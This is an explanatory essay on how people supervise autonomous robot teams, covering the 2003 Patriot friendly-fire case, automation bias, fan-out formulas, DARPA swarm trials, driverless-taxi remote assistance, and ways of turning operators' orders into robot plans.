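A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, reconstructed the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got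 no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have provided.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

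People formally supervised this system and made the decision to fire, but the software had done the analysis and the crew had almost no way to question it. They could approve or refuse, with the software's label for the aircraft as their main evidence for either choice.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to deliberate, but the Patriots in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

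Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles and mistakes just one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. It then raises 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are false even though it correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights. A crew that has learned to trust the software would therefore be misled by most of its alarms in this war.

Automation was not the only cause, as the Defense Science Board also criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. The Patriots did engage all nine ballistic missiles, apparently with success. The Patriot classifies objects and handles engagements but doesn't plan missions. The case is still relevant to planning robots because an operator who must approve a plan quickly, using only information from the robot, is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

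### Better displays, training and a share of the decisions

The Defense Science Board proposed involving the operators more by changing the software, the displays and the training. Researchers have suggested similar changes for automation in general, and the evidence differs for each one.

Displays can show the automation's goal and how far it has departed from it. For a planning robot, this might be the intended route next to the actual one, with a mark wherever the software changed the plan. Bainbridge warned that operators won't watch a display if the automation hardly ever fails, and that those who rely on the display may be helpless if it goes down in an emergency. Onnasch and colleagues looked for signs that good displays had reduced the trade-off in their 18 experiments and found none, though they had too few experiments to rule it out.

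Training has somewhat better support. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) let one group of trainees experience failures of a diagnostic aid and told another group only that failures could happen. The trainees who had experienced failures later checked the aid's proposals more thoroughly, although this did not prevent every error. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so they may overstate the drawbacks for well-prepared operators. Simulators can give people practice with rare events but, as Bainbridge pointed out, they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of fixed responses.

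A third approach leaves the operator some of the decisions. *What to Automate* (2014) attributes many of the losses in performance and safety to designers fixing the type and level of automation permanently. Designers can instead let the automation vary, for example by handing a task back to the operator from time to time. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people who temporarily got a task back under manual control were better at detecting failures after the automation resumed. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift.

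Onnasch and colleagues also recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where being able to take over matters. But they found no level of automation that gives the benefits without the drawbacks, so a team that keeps its operator practiced probably gives up some routine performance. Involvement can also add work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

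Sometimes it is better to make a quick takeover unnecessary. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A search robot with low confidence can often stop and wait while the operator works out what has happened. An aircraft in flight can't do this, and stopping is a poor option for a supply vehicle under fire. Bainbridge thought that nobody should build a system whose failures develop within seconds if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

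Armed forces will also have to decide how much manual practice to fund. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* concludes that military personnel must keep the skills to challenge machine-generated outputs and to work when systems degrade. The Pentagon plans new occupational specialties and career paths for autonomous warfare, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). If Bainbridge was right, people in those careers should regularly drive robots by hand, even if their daily work is directing whole formations, and they will need this practice more as the robots fail less often.

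## How many robots can one person direct?

Armed forces and companies want robots to plan for themselves partly so that each operator can direct more of them. Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can direct effectively at once "fan-out". *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which people handled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. In 2021, two teams in a DARPA programme reported that one person had directed more than a hundred robots. The robots had improved by then, but the job was also different because the person mostly gave orders to groups of robots.

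### A formula for fan-out

The usual estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable work. Both require deciding beforehand what counts as acceptable, such as a minimum number of rooms searched per hour.

Suppose a search robot works by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. Once she has helped it, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can help six other robots for 20 seconds each, so she can direct seven altogether. In general:

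FO = NT/IT + 1

This works only if she turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell objected that robots often have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because she hasn't noticed the problem. They add both delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If waiting adds 10 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls from 7 to 5 (120/30 + 1). A robot also waits while the operator works out what to do after turning to it, but Cummings and Mitchell count that delay as part of interaction time (IT).

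They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. One reason for caution is that queues get longer as the team grows, so a waiting time (WT) measured with four robots is probably too short for eight.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated the effect with a simulation in which one person supervised four aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The aircraft started with targets and routes, and the person changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Twelve people took part, three at each of four levels of automation.

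When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their estimates of fan-out fell by up to 67%, mainly because participants had lost track of the situation. The estimate still fell by 36% in a version where the software acted unless the operator objected, as at level 6 on the ten-level scale. The operator had little to do in that version, so there should have been few queues, but she didn't always notice when an aircraft needed her.

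All the participants supervised exactly four aircraft, so the experiment didn't test whether the lower estimates were right for larger teams.

### When several robots need help at once

NT and IT are averages, so they can look fine even when a team is about to get into trouble. The operator in the example can direct seven robots only if they need her one after another, exactly 20 seconds apart, which would keep her busy all the time. According to studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Five robots would already keep her busy 71% of the time.

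Now suppose smoke fills the building and blinds all seven robots at once. She helps them in turn, so the last robot waits two minutes and the average wait is one minute. If this happens once a day, it hardly changes the average NT or IT, so her calculated fan-out is still seven.

Robots that depend on each other cause a similar problem. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research in which two vehicles push a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them, because each push changes what the other vehicle should do. An operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they are independent, but it can grow faster when they need close coordination.

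Driverless-taxi companies have published some staffing figures. When a taxi's software cannot determine something with confidence, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane, it can request help from a person in an operations centre, who looks through the car's cameras and answers. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, said its cars were getting this help 2 to 4% of the time. It also said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If cars needed help 3% of the time, one person who was never idle could cover about 33 cars, and Cruise's staffing would have kept each assistant busy 45 to 60% of the time.

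Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, although some of the cars will have been parked or charging. If the assistants share all the requests, rather than each looking after 43 particular cars, a car has to wait only when all 70 are busy, which is much rarer than one person being busy.

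Sharing operators doesn't help much when the whole fleet has the same problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars asked a person for confirmation first, and so many requests came in together that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Planners could not have seen this problem from a staffing ratio based on an ordinary day.

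The ratio can be high partly because Waymo's assistants decide very little. They can answer a question or propose a path, but the software keeps control of the driving and chooses whether to follow the advice. An assistant doesn't need to know where the other cars are or what they are for, but the search operator needs to know this about her robots because sending one to a new room may change what the others should do.

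### Better planners ask harder questions

Better planning should raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time (NT). Cummings and Mitchell expected it to shorten interaction time (IT) as well, because the operator would have less to do. But they noted that an interaction can take a long time even with little steering if it requires a lot of thought, as when an operator gives an aircraft a new mission.

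The operator of a planning robot first has to understand a plan she didn't make, as when she takes over a robot halfway up a staircase. When the robot shares work with others, she also needs to know what they will do if she changes its task.

Better planners also change which problems reach the operator. Suppose that nine out of ten problems take her 10 seconds each and the tenth takes 110 seconds. The average IT is 20 seconds and, with an NT of 120 seconds, fan-out is 7. If a better planner solves all the easy problems by itself, the robot needs her only a tenth as often, so NT rises to about 1,200 seconds. But only the hard problems are left, so IT rises to 110 seconds. Fan-out is then about 12, compared with 61 if IT had stayed at 20 seconds.

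Directing twelve robots is still much better than directing seven, but a developer who counted only how rarely a robot asked for help would overestimate the improvement by a factor of about five. If the harder problems also took longer to notice, or came in bursts, the gain could disappear. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, rises only when neglect time (NT) grows by a larger factor than the sum of interaction time (IT) and wait time (WT).

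NT also depends on the operator's trust. If she feels she has to check a robot every two minutes, she has only two minutes at a time for other robots, even if that robot could work alone for twenty. She may be right to check, especially if the robot doesn't detect its own mistakes.

### One order for many robots

The formulas so far apply to robots directed one at a time, but an operator can also give one order to a group. If 20 seconds of her attention keeps a group of 15 robots busy for 120 seconds, she can direct seven groups, or 105 robots, by the same arithmetic. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) took roughly this approach when it tested large robot teams in mock towns where American soldiers train.

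The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Two teams sent small drones and ground robots to find and deal with mock targets. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies, bombs and pieces of information, and some could disable a robot by radio.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, and answered "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

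The team's "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town. A colleague often told the swarm commander which plans and orders to issue, so the job was closer to an operator's than a commander's. The team prepared a mission plan in phases before each run, and the swarm commander started each phase when conditions seemed right.

He could also give new orders, such as surveying a particular building. Central software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own path. According to Brown and Adams's *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), surveying one building took five aircraft, four for the sides and one for the roof. A drone with a low battery flew back by itself, and for some orders another could take its place.

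### How hard the swarm commanders worked

To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues fitted the swarm commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured background noise. Neural networks trained on earlier experiments turned these measurements into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking load. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual load from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Every five seconds, they combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

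Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377 (3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%) were in overload. The overloads occurred in eight of the shifts.

The work was uneven, which the average doesn't show. On 16 November, senior visitors came to watch, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The plan was to send out all 91 physical vehicles at once. During the 35-minute visit, 74 of them went out, many of them more than once, and 16% of the scores were in overload, compared with about 5% in the rest of the shift.

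Many vehicles got in each other's way. Brown and Adams explain that the launch area was deliberately small and that the vehicles' GPS could be off by up to five metres. Many drones also looked for a path at once. A blocked drone had to hover while it replanned, draining its battery. The swarm commander usually gave the vehicles time to resolve these conflicts themselves, but with visitors watching he started giving new orders early. His highest score came while he was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been disabled.

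So the robots needed help at the same time because one person had launched them all at once. The operator can avoid some of this by launching them in stages, though this makes for a slower start. Crowding also limits the number of robots, regardless of the operator's attention. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots to a shared area at first increased the total work done but eventually reduced it, as the robots increasingly got in each other's way.

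The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles because the radio network kept failing, and the swarm commander was struggling to get orders through. His workload then had little to do with the size of the swarm.

Interviews afterwards supported this. Both swarm commanders said that selecting individual vehicles by hand was hard work and that talking to colleagues added to the workload. One described having to pick simulated drones out of a group that included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing near the real ones. He also recalled "flying blind" during a period when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old.

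### Was it really a hundred?

The study covered only two swarm commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. This is reasonable for a first test of an expensive and possibly dangerous system, but a soldier with only a short course of training might do much worse than these two experts.

In the shifts with one swarm commander and recorded workload, the totals above 100 vehicles included simulated ones. On 16 November, for example, the team added 30 simulated vehicles after the visitors had left, and the swarm commander then deployed 103 different vehicles. Simulated vehicles always carried out their orders and never got blocked, so they probably needed less help than real ones. In one later shift the team put 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, but two people shared the command.

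The 3.1% includes shifts with far fewer vehicles, four shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated ones, and periods when technical problems kept everything on the ground, so it isn't the share of time that a person directing 100 robots is overloaded. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of an eye tracker is a clear limitation, since watching the swarm was probably a large part of the work. As in the Army's simulation with 13 soldiers, a bearable workload doesn't prove good awareness.

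Taranta and colleagues report that one operator on the other team, run by Northrop Grumman, controlled 174 physical vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is better evidence of how many machines one person can direct. The operator used a laptop and a mouse to draw areas and routes on a map, and the software divided the work among the vehicles. In one run, the operator sent out every available vehicle with nine orders and 14 drawn shapes.

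But the operator had a lot of help. A separate commander chose the objectives and changed the plan, while an engineer watched the radio network and the condition of individual robots. A field officer was responsible for safety and logistics, and eight or nine people placed, recovered and repaired vehicles. Taranta and colleagues say they split the work this way partly because each role was about as much as one person could handle. With a network specialist from the radio company, the team had 13 or 14 people, so there were about 13 vehicles per person.

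The robots mainly did reconnaissance. Errors in sensing and in estimating their positions kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably, so the team took little part in the later phases of the mission, which included a raid. Taranta and colleagues expect that more capable robots would have required more kinds of orders, especially for coordinated assaults. Entering a defended building is harder to divide into separate jobs than searching a town for tags with drones, and it may need close coordination that makes effort grow faster than the number of robots.

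The paper reports no measurements of the operator's workload. It says the operator maintained adequate situation awareness for long periods, and that most difficulties came from hardware faults and insufficient automation. These difficulties kept the operator from giving the swarm new work, and robots stood idle. The paper treats this as a temporary problem with cheap experimental robots. It may be right about the cause, but any army that uses cheap robots in large numbers will also have to deal with faults.

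### When robots join or drop out

Both teams lost vehicles during their runs and sent others out, so the size of the swarm kept changing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

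In one study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number hadn't changed, people rated their workload the same or lower after an increase, and the same or higher after a decrease. Ten drones therefore tended to feel like more work to people who had just watched twelve than to people who had just watched eight. Hunt and colleagues think some of the strain from the larger swarm lingers. These small changes had little effect on how often people got the colour right.

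The other study, with 18 people and 8 to 24 drones, included changes of up to 16 drones at once. The difference in workload disappeared after changes of eight or more. Accuracy now fell after large increases and improved after large decreases.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually, and perhaps using a large change to "shock" an operator out of lingering strain. The first suggestion is sensible, and would also have reduced the congestion at Fort Campbell. The second is riskier if the change is an increase, because people made more mistakes after increases. The evidence for both is thin, because the effects were modest and the participants only watched the drones and never gave them orders. The researchers also point out that in practice software can do most of this watching, while the operator deals with tasks and new problems.

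### A few robots and many judgements

The single supervisor in the Subterranean Challenge final had far fewer robots than supervisors in OFFSET, usually no more than about a dozen, but had to make more judgements about what the robots had found.

Each team had one hour to search a course containing 40 objects. A report earned a point only if it named the right kind of object and gave its position to within five metres. The teams had a limited number of reports, so the supervisor had to choose which of the robots' finds to send to the judges. Team CERBERUS and an Australian team each found 23 objects, and CERBERUS won on the tie-break.

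The robots had a long neglect time (NT) because they could explore without radio contact. But a person still had to interpret their results, which came in batches when a robot regained contact. With 100 robots instead, the team might have covered the course sooner and left more finds waiting for a decision.

The tags at Fort Campbell largely avoided this problem because the software looked up what each tag stood for, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a gun or a broom handle. Adams and colleagues note that a system that had to recognise real objects could make more errors and add to the swarm commander's workload. They also found drone video of little use outdoors because the picture was poor, bandwidth was scarce and vehicles often lost contact.

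### What "one person directs a hundred robots" means

The person can't be directing the hundred robots one by one. At 20 seconds per interaction, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 100 only if each robot can work alone for 33 minutes, but Adams and colleagues report that their drones' batteries typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The swarm commander could keep up only because most of the drones took off, found their way, avoided obstacles and came back on their own.

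The claim therefore means that one trained person can start a hundred robots, send them to different areas in groups, and call them back. OFFSET provides good evidence for this, at least for reconnaissance on ground the teams had mapped beforehand, with a support crew nearby. It provides much less evidence that one person can follow what each robot is doing or sort out several serious problems at once.

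A person who can direct 100 robots still may not be able to approve everything important that they do. If each robot asks for one approval every ten minutes, the operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. That is even less time than the Patriot crew had in 2003, and it leaves no time for anything else. To decide carefully about a few robots, the operator must let the others act without her approval, so she has to tell them before they leave what they may do and when they should stop.

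## How does a person's order become a robot's plan?

Suppose an operator tells two ground robots and a drone, "Search the east building, stay out of the courtyard, report any casualty." A firefighter could probably start from that order, but for a planning robot, a person or a program must first turn it into places on a map, actions the robot can perform and conditions its software can test. "The east building" has to become an outline with doors. "Search" needs a rule for when a room counts as finished. "Stay out of the courtyard" may or may not apply to a drone flying 30 metres above it, and the operator may not have thought about that.

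Even simpler orders cause this problem. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) looks at ways for one soldier to direct 3 to 10 small robots, and gives the example "you need to watch a shed in the back". If the robots haven't mapped the area behind the building, their software has nothing to match with the word "shed". If they have, it still has to work out which mapped shape is the shed.

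The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in who or what turns the order into a plan. At one extreme, developers do most of this long before the mission. At the other, software does it in the few seconds after the operator stops talking.

### Calling a play

The most laborious method, which Young and Kott call sequencing, is to give each robot its tasks, one robot after another, and then adjust the timing. The operator would draw three routes that avoid the courtyard, but the software would never receive the ban itself, so a robot that had to leave its route could drive into the courtyard.

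An operator can avoid most of this work by calling up a play, a named group behaviour designed in advance, and adjusting it. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman took the idea from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players, who all know it, work out their own moves within it.

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype of their system, Playbook, for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator might select "Airfield Denial", which means stopping the enemy from using an airfield. In the software's task library, this mission includes a flight in, an attack and a flight out. The operator has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, or go into more detail and choose, for instance, whether the aircraft fly in formation. As few as five selections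 produced a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far away for the fuel available, the planner reports that it can't produce a plan.

Miller distinguishes five things that a person can give a machine when delegating. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the search.

| What the operator gives | What the robot should do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | Every room in the east building searched |
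| A plan | Follow it, or report that it can't | Enter, search the ground floor, then go upstairs |
| Something to avoid | Avoid it if possible, and report if not | The courtyard |
| Something to include | Include it if possible, and report if not | Entry by the north door |
| A policy, meaning how much different outcomes are worth | Aim for the highest total value | One prompt casualty report is worth ten searched rooms |

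For the search order, the operator would pick a play called "search building", click on the east building and assign the three robots. Keeping the robots out of the courtyard is harder, because Miller's prototype accepted plans and things to include but not yet things to avoid, although he expected bans to be fairly easy to add. The operator could work around this by requiring the north door, which opens onto the street. But if rubble blocks that door, the planner reports failure even though another door on the street side would do.

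The play's designer probably already decided how the robots report casualties. If the designer was thinking of searches for enemy soldiers, the robots might list an injured person among their other detections at the end of the mission. The operator asked for a search and the play is called "search", so nothing on her screen shows that the designer had a different kind of search in mind.

Training can deal with much of this, because a library of twenty plays is small enough to learn and rehearse. But plays cover only situations that somebody foresaw, and users of the prototype couldn't yet create new mission types. When a play almost fits, Young and Kott suggest that the operator call it and then give one robot a separate task. She can also direct some of the play's tasks herself and delegate the rest.

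Experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots, gave early evidence that this kind of interface helps people supervise several robots. The exercise at Fort Campbell provides some evidence from real robots, because the swarm commander's order to survey a building worked much like a play.

### Handing over a goal

Playbook's prototype started from a list of actions. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, describe a scheme from Linköping University in Sweden in which the operator can hand over just a goal. Every act of delegation has the same form:

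Delegate(A, B, task, constraints)

Either a person or a robot can give an order, and either can receive one. An order includes a task and constraints. The task contains a goal and may also contain a plan for reaching it. The constraints cover things such as times, places and speeds. A goal with no plan and few constraints leaves the recipient a lot of freedom, while a list of actions with many constraints leaves very little. An operator therefore sets a robot's autonomy by what she puts in the order.

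B can accept the task only if it is able to carry it out, which the software determines by calculation. For a simple action, B must have the right equipment and enough battery, and the constraints must not contradict each other. Suppose a ground robot is 600 metres from the east building and drives at between 0.5 and 2 metres a second, so it needs between 5 and 20 minutes to get there. If the operator wants it there within 4 minutes, the constraints contradict each other and the robot can't accept the task.

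For a larger task, the software builds a tree with the whole mission at the top. Below it are parts that robots do one after another or at the same time, down to single actions such as scanning an area. The robot that accepts the mission can pass parts of it to others, which can divide them further. The robots bid for each action, and the one that would need the fewest additional resources gets it. Constraints can pass down the tree along with the tasks, so if the first robot assigns the roof to the drone, the drone can also receive the courtyard ban.

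In Doherty and Heintz's example, two unmanned aircraft deliver supplies to five survivors of a disaster. Four boxes go on a carrier that only one of the aircraft can lift, and the fifth goes to a survivor further away. The operator delegates the whole mission to one aircraft, which keeps most of the tasks and passes some to the other. The resulting plan takes 58 minutes, much longer than the operator expected, so he adds a limit of 30 minutes, which the plan breaks. Borrowing an idle third aircraft for the last delivery doesn't fix this, so the software undoes earlier assignments until it finds a different way to divide the loading. The operator inspects the new plan and approves it before the mission starts.

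This story may be only an illustration. In an experiment with what appears to be the same mission and four aircraft, the shortest time limit the software could meet was 53. The paper doesn't give a unit, but if it is minutes, a 30-minute plan was probably impossible.

The search order fits this scheme well, since it has one goal and two constraints, but it leaves open which part matters more when they conflict. Suppose a robot finds a casualty in the basement, where it has no radio contact. It could drive back upstairs to report, which would delay the rest of the search, or finish the basement first. Miller's fifth kind of delegation, the policy, is meant for such cases. If a policy values a prompt casualty report at ten searched rooms, the robot should go up unless it could search more than ten rooms in the time the trip takes. Miller's group used such policies to share out scarce radio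 bandwidth according to a commander's priorities. But few people could explain why a report should be worth ten rooms rather than five or fifty, even though the robot will act on that figure.

The software's definition of a goal can also differ from what the person meant. If the software counts a room as searched once the laser scanner has covered 90% of the floor, the robot may meet that definition and still miss a person lying behind a desk in the other 10%.

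Bidding makes the result harder to follow as well. Young and Kott describe two robots that meet in a stairwell and must decide which will patrol it. One has a cost of 15.3 for the job and the other 12.7, so the second takes it. This works without a central computer, but a commander who asks why that robot is in the stairwell gets two numbers. Young and Kott warn that people find such behaviour harder to understand and control than a plan from a single chief robot.

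### Rules that apply to every robot

A goal applies to one mission, but some limits should apply to every mission and every robot. KAoS, which Young and Kott cite as an example of policy-based control, stores such limits as separate rules. Its policies permit, forbid or require an action, unlike Miller's, which give it a value.

Authorisation rules permit or forbid an action, obligation rules require one, and another kind of rule can waive an obligation. The rules are separate from each robot's control software, so people can change them during a mission without reprogramming anything, and a newly arrived robot comes under the same rules as the others.

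The developers demonstrated KAoS on a working pier at the naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. Two people and five robots had to find and catch an intruder who was hiding among buoys, pallets and small structures. A "commander" worked remotely, using speech and a map, while a "lieutenant" walked alongside some of the robots with a computer in his backpack. The commander formed two teams by voice and told each to secure one side of the search area. He also used speech to create a rule requiring each team to tell him when it was in position.

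After the team found the intruder behind obstacles, the lieutenant tried to send in a robot that could fit through narrow gaps. That robot belonged to neither team, so the chain-of-command rules blocked his order, and he received a message that he wasn't authorised. He asked the commander, who assigned the robot to his team. The lieutenant then used a joystick to steer it past the obstacles. This was one rehearsed demonstration, so it shows that the rules can work on real robots but not how often they fail.

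The search order would become a prohibition on entering a marked area and an obligation to notify the operator of any casualty. These rules don't cover how to search the building, so the operator still needs a play or a planner for that. They also depend on what the robots detect. With GPS errors like those at Fort Campbell, a robot could be in the courtyard while its software places it outside, and the prohibition wouldn't keep it out.

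Another weakness of obligations is that a robot may become unable to meet them. When this happens, an addition to KAoS compares alternatives. If the camera of a robot on watch fails, these can include using sonar, giving the job to another robot, or removing the obligation. Removing "report any casualty" would seriously change the order, so I think an operator should be able to mark some obligations as removable only by a person.

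### Giving the order in plain language

All these methods require the operator to learn a system. Young and Kott report that in Army experiments, controlling robots and planning their missions took so much training that the work needed a dedicated soldier, a "Robotic NCO". Giving orders in plain language might remove this requirement, but the software would then have to convert the order into a plan, which a designer or a trained operator did before.

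*HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) describes a search in a simulated apartment, where a man called Danny asks a drone and a ground robot, in English, to find his lost keys. The ground robot leads the team. Its software analyses the request using a dictionary that links words to concepts, then selects a stored script for finding lost objects. The script lists what the robot should know before it starts, so the robot asks Danny what the keys look like and where he last saw them. Based on his answer, it gives priority to the entrance area. It then tells the drone to begin, and both robots report what they find until the ground robot spots the keys.

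HARMONIC plans from stored scripts and doesn't rely on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The scripts make its behaviour fairly predictable, but a person has to write them, as with plays. Oruganti and colleagues ran the system only in simulation and give no success rates.

A language model can handle orders that nobody has written a script for. It typically receives the order with a list of the robots, their abilities and the known places. It splits the order into subtasks, such as entering a building and scanning each room. Another program compares the subtasks with what each robot can do, and a conventional planner works out the routes and timing.

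In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and other Google researchers tested an early version with a single kitchen robot. For each possible action, the system multiplied the language model's estimate that the action would help with the request by the robot's estimated chance of success from where it was. On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the system chose the right actions 84% of the time and carried them out successfully 74% of the time. It tended to stop too early on long tasks and had trouble with negations. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that these percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but tests should still include negations such as "stay out of the courtyard."

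The method also needs a way to represent what the robot is allowed to do, and a better language model alone won't provide it. Suppose the model gives "open the north door" a score of 0.6 and "drive through the courtyard to the back door" a score of 0.2. The ground robot has no arm, so its chance of opening the door is only 0.05, while its chance of driving through the courtyard is 0.9. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.18. The robot therefore heads for the courtyard even if it isn't allowed there, because the chance of success measures only its ability.

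### The Pentagon's prize challenge

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for whole fleets of many kinds of unmanned vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one.

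Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* includes a sample order for vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line, so a language model could turn it into a list of conditions and still leave those gaps. A soldier would fill them from training and from what happened that morning, and the software also needs a source for this information.

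In some entries to the Pentagon's drone swarm competition, an OpenAI model would translate spoken commands into digital instructions but wouldn't operate the drones or have authority over targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). DroneDJ (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that several people familiar with the contest consider it critical to limit generative AI to translation, because language models make errors.

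This is a sensible limit, but translating an order already decides much of what it means. A program that turns "stay out of the courtyard" into a shape on a map also has to give the shape a height, which determines whether the drone may fly over the courtyard. If the program sets the wrong height, the drone can break the order even when both it and the planner work correctly.

The Pentagon has tested the entries live, partly to see whether they reduce the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The contest was supposed to last six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that ten months after the launch, the Pentagon was still promising to publish the results at the end of the contest. A useful report would include how often the software misinterpreted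 orders as well as how quickly operators could give them.

### Reading the plan back

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions over the radio so that the controller can catch mistakes. Robots can repeat orders too, but this catches only some errors. A repetition exposes the mistake when the software transcribes "stay out of the courtyard" as "stake out the courtyard". If the software transcribes every word correctly but wrongly applies the ban only to the ground robots, repeating the words won't reveal the error.

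It is better for the robot to state what it will do. In this case, it might report that two ground robots will enter by the north door, the drone will cross the courtyard at 30 metres, and a list of casualties will follow when the search is over. The operator can then see that the drone's route may be a problem and that the list will come too late, because she wanted to hear about casualties immediately.

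The 58-minute supply mission shows how this can help. The operator didn't have to check each assignment, because the total time alone showed that the plan wasn't what he wanted. In *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, DeKoven and Murphy want the system to go beyond a read-back by commenting on an operator's own plan and suggesting useful alternatives, such as a different entrance if hers leads past the courtyard.

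Neither the supply mission nor the pier exercise shows how many misunderstandings a read-back catches. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it will miss some, since an operator who has heard forty correct plans may not listen closely to the next one. The read-back should therefore be short. The operator already knows that she asked for a search of the east building, so the read-back should concentrate on what the software added to the order, such as the drone's height over the courtyard.

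She also needs to know whether the drone has received her correction. Breaking Defense reports that the rules of the Pentagon's challenge require the software to show realistically which vehicles are in contact and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Without this information, the operator might tell the drone to avoid the courtyard and assume it will, while it is out of range and still following the old plan.

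### Checking the plan with a separate program

A program that compares the plan with the constraints can catch errors that are hard for a person to see. For example, a route with no stops in the courtyard may still cross it between stops. An operator reading the list of stops could easily miss the crossing, but simple geometry software will always find it if the map is right.

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of such a check in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* by giving language models puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved about a third of them on its own. When a separate program checked each plan and sent the errors back for another attempt, GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of 50. The improvement depended on familiar wording. When the actions were renamed to unrelated words, GPT-4 solved only 10%, even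 with the checker's help.

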